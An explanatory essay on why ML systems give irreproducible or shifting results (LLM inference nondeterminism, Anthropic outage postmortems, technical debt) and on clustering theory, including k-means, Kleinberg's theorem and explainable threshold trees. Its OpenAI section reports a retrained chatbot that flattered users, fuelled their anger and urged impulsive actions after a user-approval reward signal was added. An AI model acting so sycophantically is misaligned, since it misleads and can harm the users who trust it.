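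In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to a summary on OpenAI's user forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Suiche notes in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* that the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

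Many engineers had blamed such differences on parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's reply that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no operation whose result depends on that order. Instead, the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. The lab expects the same problem on other kinds of chip.

When the researchers replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS has since built this approach into SGLang, its software for running language models. Suiche calls the problem a fundamental trade-off between identical results and speed, not a bug anyone can patch. But operators can choose which to prioritize, and an auditor who needs to reproduce a decision may well accept a slower system. Rounding explains only why one run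 produced "New York City" and another "Queens". It doesn't explain why the model gave the two nearly equal scores, which depends on its weights.

### Anthropic's three faults

In August and September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure around the models.

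From 5 August, Anthropic's servers sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer texts. The error affected only 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how traffic was distributed. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Users whose request had gone to the wrong machine were likely to have their next one sent there too, while other users noticed nothing. On 25 August, engineers introduced a separate configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

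A rounding problem led engineers to the remaining fault. The models calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but by default the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when they believed they had fixed the cause.

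The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. Its behaviour also changed depending on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

The three faults were hard to trace because each produced different symptoms on different hardware and at different rates. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because the models often recover from an isolated mistake. Its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read to find examples. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company couldn't clearly connect them to its recent changes, and it didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change. This is the company's own account, though it includes code that reproduces the errors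 caused by the rounding problem and the faulty method.

### Why one change can alter everything

Engineers also change the model itself or the data that go into it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google explained why such changes are hard to contain. *Technical debt* is the programmers' term for the extra work that quick solutions create later. In ordinary software, a good design can confine a change to one part of the program, but Sculley and colleagues concluded that "changing anything changes everything" in a learned model, because the model mixes its inputs together.

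Suppose "prize" and "winner" usually occur together in spam, and training has given each a weight of 0.6. A message containing both scores 1.2, so a filter with a threshold of 1 blocks it. A school newsletter about a prize-giving contains only "prize", scores 0.6 and gets through. Then another team changes the word counter by mistake, and the count for "winner" is always zero. The spam now gets through too, until retraining raises the weight of "prize" to 1.2. The filter catches the spam again but also blocks the newsletter, which never contained "winner".

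The filter's input may come from another model, such as one that rates each sender's reputation. If that model rates new senders too harshly, the filter will have adjusted to the error during training. When the team that runs the other model corrects the error, the filter can get worse even though its own code and weights haven't changed. Sculley and colleagues warned about such unannounced improvements, and about model outputs being used without the owners' knowledge.

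The world can also change while every part of the system stays the same, which is called *data drift*. The mix of messages may shift, as when an office starts to write in a second language. The same words may also take on a new meaning, as when a company named "Prize" becomes an important customer. Retraining on recent messages can help in both cases, but it may also change decisions unrelated to the drift.

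### Retraining at OpenAI

An update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of retraining that went wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how an update on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. By then the model had gone through five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025).

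This kind of training adjusts a model to increase its *reward signals*, which are numerical ratings of its answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed its changes had weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This could happen without anyone altering the main signal. For example, a candid answer might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone, but if training uses the average of the two scores, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60.

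Before launch, some testers found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the episode. The testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect it. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, people rated the new version favourably, and OpenAI launched it. But if users' approval was part of the cause of the sycophancy, the A/B tests could hardly have revealed it.

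A later case shows how such a habit can outlast the version in which it began. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in the model's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. A reward signal for good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the other responses.

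A feedback loop during training had spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and its employees noticed the goblins in that model's answers too.

A preference for certain kinds of advice or certain applicants could spread in the same way as mentions of goblins, but it would be much harder to notice because there would be no single word to count.

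### What better records would solve

Engineers could easily find some of these causes if they kept the right records. A log of the software version, settings, machine and batch size for each request would let them repeat a run under the same conditions. A note that Weka had rescaled the features would have warned users about rotation. OpenAI could link the goblin habit to one personality only because it could tell which responses that personality had produced.

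Records are less useful when several changes overlap. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, again complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes to the product around the models. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic knew the date of each change, but the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

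The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week. A log could have listed the instruction about length as a possible cause, but measuring its effect required an experiment. Anthropic removed lines from the model's standing instructions and measured the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop that the original tests had missed.

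A record also preserves its writers' mistakes. Anthropic's engineers had an explanation for the December 2024 workaround, but they did not know that it was also hiding a second fault. A silent error leaves an even more misleading record, because the log contains a plausible wrong number and no sign that anything went wrong. Finding such an error requires a second program to compare results with, as in the Dark Energy Survey, or an expectation to test the result against, as in METTLE.

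Data drift may not show up in a log of changes, because nobody changed the system. A log of inputs can show that the mixture of messages has shifted. To detect a change in what the same words mean, people have to label new messages and compare their labels with the filter's decisions. More detailed input logs also contain more of what users wrote, and the privacy controls that slowed Anthropic's engineers exist to keep them from reading that text.

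## Who sets the criterion when an algorithm groups unlabelled data?

An analyst can have a clustering program's code, its settings and every intermediate number, and still be unable to say why the items should form these groups rather than others. This happens even with k-means, one of the most widely used clustering algorithms. It is simple enough to run by hand on four customers, so every step is visible.

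### K-means on four customers

Suppose a shop knows how many weeks ago each of four customers last ordered and how many times each has complained. Plotted on a graph, the customers are at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 3), the corners of a rectangle. The shop wants to divide them into two groups.

K-means gives every possible grouping a cost. Each group has a *centre*, the mean of its members' measurements, and the cost adds up the squared distances between the customers and the centres of their own groups:

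cost = Σ ‖xᵢ − centre of xᵢ's group‖²

Here xᵢ stands for the measurements of customer *i*, and the best grouping has the lowest cost. The left-right split separates the two customers who ordered this week from the two who last ordered four weeks ago. The centres are (0, 1.5) and (4, 1.5), every customer is 1.5 from a centre, and the cost is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The top-bottom split separates the customers with three complaints from those with none. Every customer is then 2 from a centre, so the cost is 4 × 2² = 16. The five other ways to form two groups all cost more than 16, so the left-right split is best.

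There are more than 10²⁹ ways to split 100 customers into two groups, far too many to check. Programs therefore start from two provisional centres. They assign each customer to the nearest centre, move each centre to the mean of its customers, and repeat until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between customers and their centres, and the number of groupings is finite, so the program always stops, but it may not stop at the best grouping.

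If the program starts from the centres (2, 0) and (2, 3), for example, the two bottom customers are 2 from the lower centre and about 3.6 from the upper one, so they form one group and the top customers form the other. The means of these groups are again (2, 0) and (2, 3), so the centres don't move and the program is stuck at a cost of 16. It can also get stuck this way if it picks two of the customers at random as its starting centres. Four of the six possible pairs lead to left against right, but the other two lead to top against bottom.

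The usual remedy is to run the program several times and keep the result with the lowest score. Ten random starts would all get stuck on a worse grouping only about once in 59,000 attempts. This works because the scores are enough to tell which of two results is better, but not whether the shop should have scored them this way.

### Choices that change the answer

Suppose the shop records the time since the last order in fortnights instead of weeks. This puts the customers at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Left against right still has a score of 9, but top against bottom now has a lower score, 4, so it becomes the best grouping. The customers are the same and the program has made no mistake. By changing the unit, the shop has made a difference of one complaint count as much as a difference of two weeks, instead of one.

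Many programs, including Weka's k-means, rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. This removes the effect of the choice of unit, but it introduces another weighting, in which the whole range of one feature counts as much as the whole range of any other. After rescaling, the four customers form a square and the two groupings tie, so the starting centres determine the result.

The choice of features has a similar effect. If the shop leaves out complaints, the difference between left and right no longer affects the grouping, and the same happens to the difference between top and bottom if it leaves out the time since the last order. A shop that counts complaints in one column and complaint emails in another, with the same numbers in both, doubles the weight of complaints without intending to.

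| Grouping | Weeks | Fortnights | Both features rescaled | Weeks, complaints entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 9 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Top against bottom | 16 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Diagonal pairs | 25 | 13 | 2 | 34 |
| One customer against three | 16.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 22.7 |

Automatic methods for selecting features do not solve this problem. In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2018) gives the example of a dataset with students' marks and social background. A researcher might want to group the students by their marks in science, their marks in the humanities, their background or everything together. These groupings mean different things, and no program can work out which one the researcher should be interested in.

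The shop also has to choose the number of groups. The lowest possible cost for the four customers, measured in weeks, is 25 with one group, 9 with two, 4.5 with three and 0 with four. More groups reduce the cost until every customer has a separate group, so the cost alone cannot set the number. (With three groups there is also a tie, because the program can split either the left pair or the right pair.)

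One common way to choose the number of groups is the elbow method, which looks for the point after which extra groups bring much less improvement. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn define the elbow in *Clustering Redemption* as the number of groups *k* that gives the largest ratio of the best cost with *k* − 1 groups to the best cost with *k*. For the customers, the ratio is 25/9, or about 2.8, for two groups and 9/4.5 = 2 for three, so the method chooses two. But the definition rules out a single group, so the method would report at least two groups even in data that had none.

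Finally, the shop could measure distance differently. Textbooks often show a ball of points surrounded by a wide ring, and say that k-means fails because it does not separate the two. Hennig replies that the largest distances are between points on opposite sides of the ring, so by one reasonable standard the ring is a poor group. A path-based distance would treat those points as close, because a chain of short steps around the ring connects them. If a researcher has good reasons for using ordinary distance and k-means, Hennig suggests, she should question the intuition that the ring is a group. There were already many options in 1969, when the software package CLUSTAN 1B offered over 400 ways to cluster the same data, according to Hanson's *Machine Learning, Clustering and Polymorphy* (1985).

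### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

General principles might rule out most of these options. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that three simple principles already rule out all of them. He considered any method that takes a table of distances between items and returns one grouping, and asked whether it could meet these conditions:

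- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, there is some table of distances for which the method returns it.
- **Consistency:** if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between the groups grow or stay the same, the grouping does not change.

Scale invariance does not cover a change from weeks to fortnights, because that change shrinks distances along only one feature. The theorem starts from a table of distances, so the features and units must be chosen before it applies.

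The four customers are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a method is scale invariant and consistent, and splits them into left and right for the original distances, which are 3 within each group and 4 or 5 between groups. By consistency, it must return the same split whenever the distances within these groups are at most 3 and those between them are at least 5. Suppose the method also puts all four customers into one group for some other table of distances, the smallest of which is 1. Every distance is then within the group, so by consistency the method must return the single group whenever no distance is larger than 1.

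In another table, the distances are 0.6 within the left and right pairs and 1 between them. No distance is larger than 1, so the method returns the single group. Multiplying every distance by 5 gives 3 and 5, for which the method has to separate the left pair from the right pair. But scale invariance requires the same result for both tables, so the method cannot return both groupings.

The left-right split is a *refinement* of the single group because it divides a group without mixing members of different groups. With one more level of distances, the same argument works for any grouping and any refinement of it. A scale-invariant and consistent method can therefore never return both, even for different sets of distances. Richness requires that a method can return every grouping, including refinements of others, so no method can meet all three conditions.

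*Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) notes that a method can still meet any two of the conditions. Single linkage, which joins the closest items first and then the next closest, can fail any one of them, depending on when it stops. It is not rich if it stops at a fixed number of groups, and not scale invariant if it stops when the remaining distances exceed a fixed length.

If the method stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it is not consistent. Suppose the fraction is 0.7. The largest distance between the four customers is 5, so the method joins customers up to 3.5 apart and groups the two on the left together and the two on the right together. If the distance between one customer on the left and the one diagonally opposite grows from 5 to 6, the limit rises to 4.2. The method then also joins customers who are 4 apart, so all four end up in one group, even though the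 only change was to move two members of different groups further apart.

### Is consistency a reasonable condition?

K-means with a fixed number of groups does not satisfy richness, and critics have suggested relaxing that requirement so that a method only has to be able to produce every grouping with that number of groups. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that k-means would still fail Kleinberg's axioms, because it also violates consistency.

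Suppose 100 customers are all at a distance of 1 from one another, which is possible with enough features, and one more customer is at a distance of 2 from each of them. The best k-means division into two groups separates the distant customer from the 100, and the squared distances from customers to their group's centre then add up to 49.5. If the 100 draw together into two tight bunches of 50, with the bunches still 1 apart, no distance within the large group has grown and no distance between the groups has shrunk, so consistency requires the old grouping. But the total for the old grouping is now 25, and putting one bunch alone and the other with the distant customer reduces it to about 3.9, so k-means switches to that grouping.

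Neither result looks right, because most people would now see three groups. This is the main objection to consistency, and Cohen-Addad and colleagues revise the condition to answer it. They require a method to keep its grouping only when the best number of groups, as chosen by the elbow method, stays the same. Single linkage meets this version along with scale invariance and richness.

K-means does not always meet it, but Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that it does for data with clear groups of similar size. The largest group may have at most one and a half times as many members as the smallest, and every item must be more than 5.3 times as far from the other centres as from its own. The four customers do not meet the distance condition, because each is 1.5 from one centre and about 4.3 from the other, which is less than three times as far.

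*Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms*, a 2023 paper, reaches a similar result while keeping Kleinberg's original conditions. A version of k-means can meet all three conditions if they apply only to data with large enough gaps between the groups, though according to the paper these gaps must be very large.

Ben-David and Ackerman removed the contradiction by applying the conditions to a measure of how good a grouping is, instead of to the method that produces groupings. Cohen-Addad and colleagues object that this requires too little, because when groups become tighter and further apart, the old grouping's score must not get worse, but another grouping may still end up with a better score. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) similarly objects that conditions on a quality measure place no requirements on the clustering method itself.

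According to the same paper, it would be disastrous for the field if its natural axioms contradicted one another. A contradiction would be disastrous if every clustering method had to satisfy all the axioms. Other researchers use such axioms only to classify methods. In that case the theorem is useful to the shop, which can look up which axiom a method violates and decide whether that matters for its purpose.

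In the most recent repair, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) consider methods that return a hierarchy, in which large groups can contain smaller ones. A hierarchy can keep the group of 100 customers and also show the two bunches inside it, so the extra structure no longer conflicts with consistency. They prove that a method can meet hierarchical versions of all three conditions, plus a fourth, that the items' names don't affect the result. A form of single linkage that joins all tied groups at once meets all four, but similar forms of five other standard linkage methods do not.

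But infinitely many methods meet the conditions. One family counts a set of items as a group if the largest distance between its members, divided by the smallest distance from a member to an outsider, is below a threshold. For the left pair of customers, this ratio is 3/4 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the method reports the left pair and the right pair as groups, but with 0.7 it reports only the single customers and the whole set. Both thresholds meet all the conditions, so someone still has to choose between them. Kuroda and colleagues also show that no method meeting the conditions finds all the groups that the others find, because some of those groups overlap in ways that no single hierarchy allows.

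### The ugly duckling theorem

All these methods start from distances, so the similarity between any two items is already set. The physicist Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem concerns how that similarity is set. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) credits the proof to Watanabe and Donovan in 1969. The theorem is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story because it implies that the duckling resembles any swan as much as one swan resembles another.

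Suppose that two things are similar to the extent that they share properties, and that belonging to any given set counts as a property. Four customers have 2⁴ = 16 sets. The two customers on the left both belong to four of them: the set of just those two, the two sets that add one of the other customers, and the set of all four. In general, any two of *n* objects share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other *n* − 2 objects may or may not belong to the set. If all properties count equally, all pairs are equally similar, and there is no basis for grouping anything.

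Most of these sets are not properties that anyone cares about. For example, the customers at (4, 0) and (0, 3) share the property of having either waited four weeks or complained three times, but not both, and few shops would group customers by that. The theorem shows that a judgement of similarity depends on giving some properties more weight than others. The shop does this when it chooses two columns for its table.

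*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) proposes weighting properties by simplicity, so that a property counts for more if short computer programs can generate the corresponding set. An adjustable parameter, similar to temperature in physics, controls how strong this preference is. At one extreme only the shortest program counts, and at the other all programs count almost equally, which brings back the ugly duckling result.

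This makes the weighting explicit, but someone still has to choose the temperature and the programming language, which affects the length of a program. In a language with a basic command for "one or the other but not both", the odd property of the diagonal pair would have a short program. Imafuku connects the theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that reasoning from past cases to new ones depends on which properties people favour.

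### Do true clusters depend on the aim?

Hennig concludes that a dataset has no single true clustering. What counts as a true cluster depends on the researcher's purpose. If someone wants to show users of an image database one typical picture from each group, every picture should be close to its group's centre, and k-means is suitable because it minimises those distances. Biologists who want to separate species may find k-means misleading, because some species vary much more than others, and k-means penalises groups with large internal distances.

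He lists 13 features that people may want in clusters, including small distances within groups, wide gaps between them, similar sizes and stability when the data change slightly. These can conflict. A long, dense chain of points has no gaps, but its ends may be far apart, so a researcher may have to choose between keeping the chain whole and keeping distances within groups small.

More data would not always settle which grouping is correct. Hennig constructs an artificial population by mixing five bell-shaped distributions, two of which have the same centre. Even though this population is known exactly, it can be divided into five groups, one for each distribution, or four, one for each peak in the density. Counting only the regions where the density exceeds a suitable cut-off gives three groups, and k-means with five groups divides the population in yet another way. Each of these four answers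 is correct by its own definition.

Hennig takes from constructivism the view that people form categories through their own activity and communication, and cannot check them against a reality free of any observer. He also adopts the view in Hasok Chang's "active scientific realism" that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will, so researchers cannot make up groups as they like. Hennig has often advised researchers who realised only on seeing the result that they had specified the wrong kind of cluster, for example because some groups were too small to be useful. He thinks they should then revise the specification, but will normally need to confirm the new result on fresh data.

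Many philosophers believe instead that some groups exist whether or not anyone has a use for them. They call such groups *natural kinds*, and the usual candidates are chemical elements and biological species. Gold and lead, for example, differ in density, melting point, colour and number of protons per atom. Pure samples of gold are nearly identical to one another, and so are pure samples of lead. K-means with two groups will therefore separate the two metals whether a laboratory records melting point in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and whether or not it includes density. On this view, the example of the four customers shows only that results are unstable when the data has hardly any structure, since the customers' groups are 4 apart and 3 across.

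This reply has some mathematical support. Kuroda and colleagues prove that any finite collection of methods that meet their conditions will agree on groups that are far enough apart. But how far apart they must be depends on the methods in the collection, and for any group with more than one item but not the whole set, some method that meets the conditions will leave it out. This agreement also holds only for a given table of distances. For gold and lead, the stronger evidence is that quite different measurements lead to the same groups.

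A researcher can look for this kind of evidence in her own data by changing the units and features within reason to see whether the groups persist, and by checking whether they differ in something the program never used. If customers in the left group order again far more often than those in the right group, the division reflects more than the choice of weeks over fortnights. Stability alone is not enough, though. If two clinics use differently calibrated instruments, a program may reliably divide the patients by clinic, producing stable groups that are not kinds of patient.

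Hennig accepts part of the realist reply, agreeing that some categories seem impossible to escape and that scientists should aim for stable classifications that others can accept. But like Goodman, he rejects the word "natural" if it gives some categories special authority. Species show why he is cautious. Biologists often define a species by which organisms can interbreed, but they usually have to work from genetic data. Populations that live far apart may differ genetically and still be able to interbreed, and there are real groupings above and below the level of species. Even if all of these groupings exist in nature, a biologist still has to decide how much genetic difference makes two populations separate species.

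The two sides therefore disagree less about practice than about what makes a grouping true. Realists can accept that the same things belong to several real groupings, and Hennig can accept that observations rule many groupings out. For many practical purposes the dispute doesn't matter, because people also want groups where no natural ones exist. In Hennig's example, a company dividing its market into segments benefits from any real gaps it finds between customers, but it needs segments even if there are none.

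### Unstated, unjustified and hidden criteria

Suppose the shop uses the grouping in weeks and sends a discount to the right-hand group. A customer asks why she did not get one. The shop can tell her that she last ordered this week, and that the program puts customers in the discount group if their last order was more than two weeks ago, halfway between the two centres. This is a complete account of how the program sorted her. (With dozens of features, it is harder to find a short rule that describes each group.)

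She might then ask why the shop went by her last order and not by her three complaints. The reason is that someone recorded the time in weeks. If nobody wrote down the unit, or knew that the software rescales the features, the criterion is *unstated*, and better documentation would solve the problem. Hennig asks researchers to be open about the kind of cluster they are looking for, because he thinks openness, rather than a unique answer, makes clustering scientific.

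The criterion may also be stated but *unjustified*. The shop can publish the unit, the features and the number of groups without having a reason for any of them. To justify them, it has to say what the groups are for. It has a good reason to group customers by their last order if it wants to win back those who have stopped ordering, and by complaints if it wants to make up for bad service. Studying the program more closely would not provide such a reason, since the program is already fully understood.

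A criterion is *hidden* when people with full access to the system cannot state it. The criterion is not hidden when k-means groups customers by weeks and complaints. But many companies now run k-means on embeddings from a neural network, and the individual numbers in an embedding often have no known meaning. If the shop did this, it could still report which centre a customer was nearest to, but it might not know what she had in common with the other customers in her group.

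## Can a cluster be explained in words or simple rules?

K-means puts a customer in a group because she is nearer to that group's centre than to any other. This explanation is always complete, but it is harder to restate in terms of her features. The shop with four customers could describe a group as "more than two weeks since the last order" only because its two centres differed in a single feature.

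Suppose a second shop has six customers and records the same two features, weeks since the last order and number of complaints. K-means puts (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) in a low group with its centre at (1, 1), and (6, 3), (3, 6) and (6, 6) in a high group with its centre at (5, 5). This is the best division into two groups, with a cost of 24. In general, an item *x* is nearer to centre *a* than to centre *b* if

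2(a − b) · x > ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

Each feature therefore has a weight equal to twice the difference between the two centres in that feature. In the example of six customers, a customer is in the high group if 8 × weeks + 8 × complaints > 48, which simplifies to weeks + complaints > 6.

That rule is short, but nobody at the shop has a name for the sum of weeks and complaints. With 30 features and five groups, each group can have a boundary with each of the other four, so its full membership rule may contain 120 weights. As with Burrell's spam filter, every weight would be known, but the rule would have no human meaning.

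### Threshold trees

In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues proposed forming the groups with rules that people can read. A *threshold tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, such as "More than 4.5 weeks?" Every path through the questions ends in a leaf, and each leaf is one group. A tree for *k* groups has *k* − 1 questions, so it uses at most *k* − 1 features, however many columns the table has. The shop can explain why a customer is in her group by listing the questions on her path and her answers.

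Sometimes a tree needs all *k* − 1 features. Suppose three customers have each made one complaint, one about lateness, one about damage and one about rudeness, and a fourth has made none. With four groups, k-means puts each customer in a separate group, so the total squared distance from customers to their group centres is zero. A tree that ignores any one type of complaint cannot distinguish the customer who made it from the one who never complained.

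To build a tree, Dasgupta and colleagues start from an ordinary k-means result and repeatedly choose the cut that separates the fewest items from their own centres. They show that a seemingly simpler method, training a standard decision tree with the group numbers as labels, can give very poor results. In their example, 500 points are close to (−2, 0), another 500 are close to (2, 0), and two outliers are far above them at (−2, *v*) and (2, *v*). The best three groups are the two sets of 500 points and the pair of outliers.

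A standard algorithm called ID3 first cuts between the crowds, because that cut gives the most information about the labels, but it also separates the outliers from each other. A tree with three leaves allows only one more cut, so at least one outlier has to share a group with a crowd, and the clustering error grows without limit as *v* increases. A tree that cuts off both outliers first avoids this problem.

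### The price of explainability

A tree with two leaves can cut the six customers in four ways, and each puts one customer in the wrong group. A cut at 4.5 weeks, for example, moves the customer with three weeks and six complaints to the low group. Using a readable rule raises the clustering cost from 24 to 38.25, or 59%, whichever cut the shop chooses. It doesn't raise the cost for the first shop's four customers, because their best grouping is already a cut on one feature.

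The *price of explainability* is the largest ratio, over all datasets, of the cost of the best tree clustering to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. For two groups, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the k-means price is at most 4, and found data with many features for which the ratio is close to 3.

The results are most precise for *k-medians*, a relative of k-means that measures distance by adding up the differences along each feature without squaring them. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that the price of explainability for k-medians is at most 1 + H(*k* − 1), where H(*k* − 1) is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1). For five groups, the limit is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 3.08.

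They obtained it by studying a very simple method, which chooses cuts at random from all those that separate some of the centres. Two centres are enough to show how it works. Suppose a customer is at (0, 0), her own centre is 1 away along the first feature, and another centre is *D* away along the second. The possible cuts cover a length of 1 on the first feature and *D* on the second. With probability 1/(1 + *D*), the cut separates her from her own centre and leaves her with the one at distance *D*. Otherwise she keeps her own centre, at distance 1. Her expected distance is therefore

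D/(1 + D) × 1 + 1/(1 + D) × D = 2D/(1 + D)

If *D* is 9, this is 1.8, and for very large *D* it is almost 2. The further away the wrong centre is, the more a mistake adds to the distance, but the less likely a mistake becomes, so the expected distance never quite doubles.

More centres create more chances to make this mistake. If four far centres each lie on a separate feature at a large distance *D*, the first cut has a chance of about 1/(4*D*) of separating the customer from her own centre. She would then be about *D* away from the centre she is assigned to, so this risk adds about 1/4 to the expected distance. If the cut removes one of the far centres instead, the next cut adds about 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. Together with the original distance of 1, this gives 3.08. Several research groups had found a proof for centres on separate features, but Gupta and colleagues solved the hard part by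 showing that no other arrangement is worse. Since the random method stays within the limit on average, at least one tree must do so.

Other datasets show that no method can do much better. Dasgupta and colleagues place *k* centres at random corners of a cube with *d* dimensions and surround each with *d* points at distance 1. Any two corners differ in about half the features, so a point separated from its centre ends up about *d*/2 from its new one. Each level of the tree separates about one point from each centre, and a tree needs at least log₂ *k* levels to separate *k* centres. The total distance from points to their centres therefore grows by a factor of about half of log₂ *k*, which is 5 for 1,024 groups. Gupta and colleagues construct less symmetrical data that raises the factor to nearly ln *k*. For 1,024 groups, that is about 6.9, and their upper limit is about 8.5.

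Using simple rules increases the error much more for k-means. In the example with two centres, the expected squared distance after a random cut is D/(1 + D) × 1 + 1/(1 + D) × D², which equals *D* and so grows without limit as *D* grows. Methods for k-means therefore have to choose their cuts more carefully. Gupta and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the error is multiplied by between *k* and *k* ln ln *k*, up to a constant factor. They suspect that the lower bound is correct. The two bounds are close, since ln ln *k* is less than 2 even for 1,000 groups.

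These figures don't predict how much worse a tree will do on a shop's own data. They describe datasets that mathematicians designed to make trees do badly, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often allow good trees. The shop can estimate its own ratio by running k-means, building a tree and comparing their errors. If the tree does much worse, it may be hard to find out whether a better one exists. Gupta and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always find a tree whose error is within a factor of about half of ln *k* of the best tree's, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With two groups, a program can find the best tree by trying every cut.

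### Larger trees

Most of this work assumes that the groups have centres, but *SPEX* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) can fit a tree to any grouping, however it was produced. It links every pair of items in the same group, then looks for cuts on one feature that break few links relative to the number on either side. It can therefore describe two interlocking crescents of points, which k-means cannot find but other clustering methods can. A variant needs no existing groups and links each item to its nearest neighbours instead.

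Argov and Wagner report favourable results compared with earlier methods on a range of datasets. Their experiments also bear on the example with the two outliers, which some researchers had suspected was just a curiosity. Small tests had suggested that standard decision trees do well in practice, but in Argov and Wagner's larger tests, a standard algorithm called CART performed poorly on real data.

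Their method also allows more leaves than groups, which lowers the clustering cost. The shop with six customers could ask "More than 4.5 weeks?" and, if the answer is no, "More than 4.5 complaints?" Two of the three leaves then belong to the high group, and all six customers are in their original groups, so the cost returns to 24. A tree with a leaf for every customer can reproduce any grouping exactly, but it explains no more than a list of names would.

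Questions that combine several features also avoid the loss in clustering quality. Argov and Wagner cite earlier work showing that trees with such questions can reproduce any k-means result exactly. For the six customers, the single question "Do weeks and complaints add up to more than 6?" is enough. But this question only restates the k-means boundary, and with 30 features it would contain 30 weights.

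### Tracing a group back to its features

Instead of changing the groups to make them readable, people can keep them and add a post-hoc explanation. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, do this by first rewriting k-means as a neural network with two layers, which gives exactly the same groups. Each unit in its first layer compares the item's own group *c* with one rival group *k*:

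hₖ = ‖x − centre of k‖² − ‖x − centre of c‖²

This number is positive if the item is nearer to its own cluster's centre than to the rival's. The squares of the item's measurements cancel, so the number is a weighted sum of the features. The second layer takes a smoothed minimum of these numbers, the smallest of which belongs to the closest rival.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* works backwards from the output score. Layer by layer, it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until each input feature has a share. The result is often a heat map that highlights the pixels or words with the largest shares.

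This division depends on which customer the shop uses for comparison. The customer with six weeks and three complaints has a score for the high group of 8 × 6 + 8 × 3 − 48 = 24. If the shop sets the constant aside, weeks contribute 48 and complaints 24, so complaints seem to count half as much. If it measures instead from (3, 3), the point halfway between the centres, weeks contribute 8 × (6 − 3) = 24 and complaints 8 × (3 − 3) = 0, so complaints seem not to count at all. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares her with an imaginary customer at (0, 0) and the second with one at (3, 3). A heat map is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it uses.

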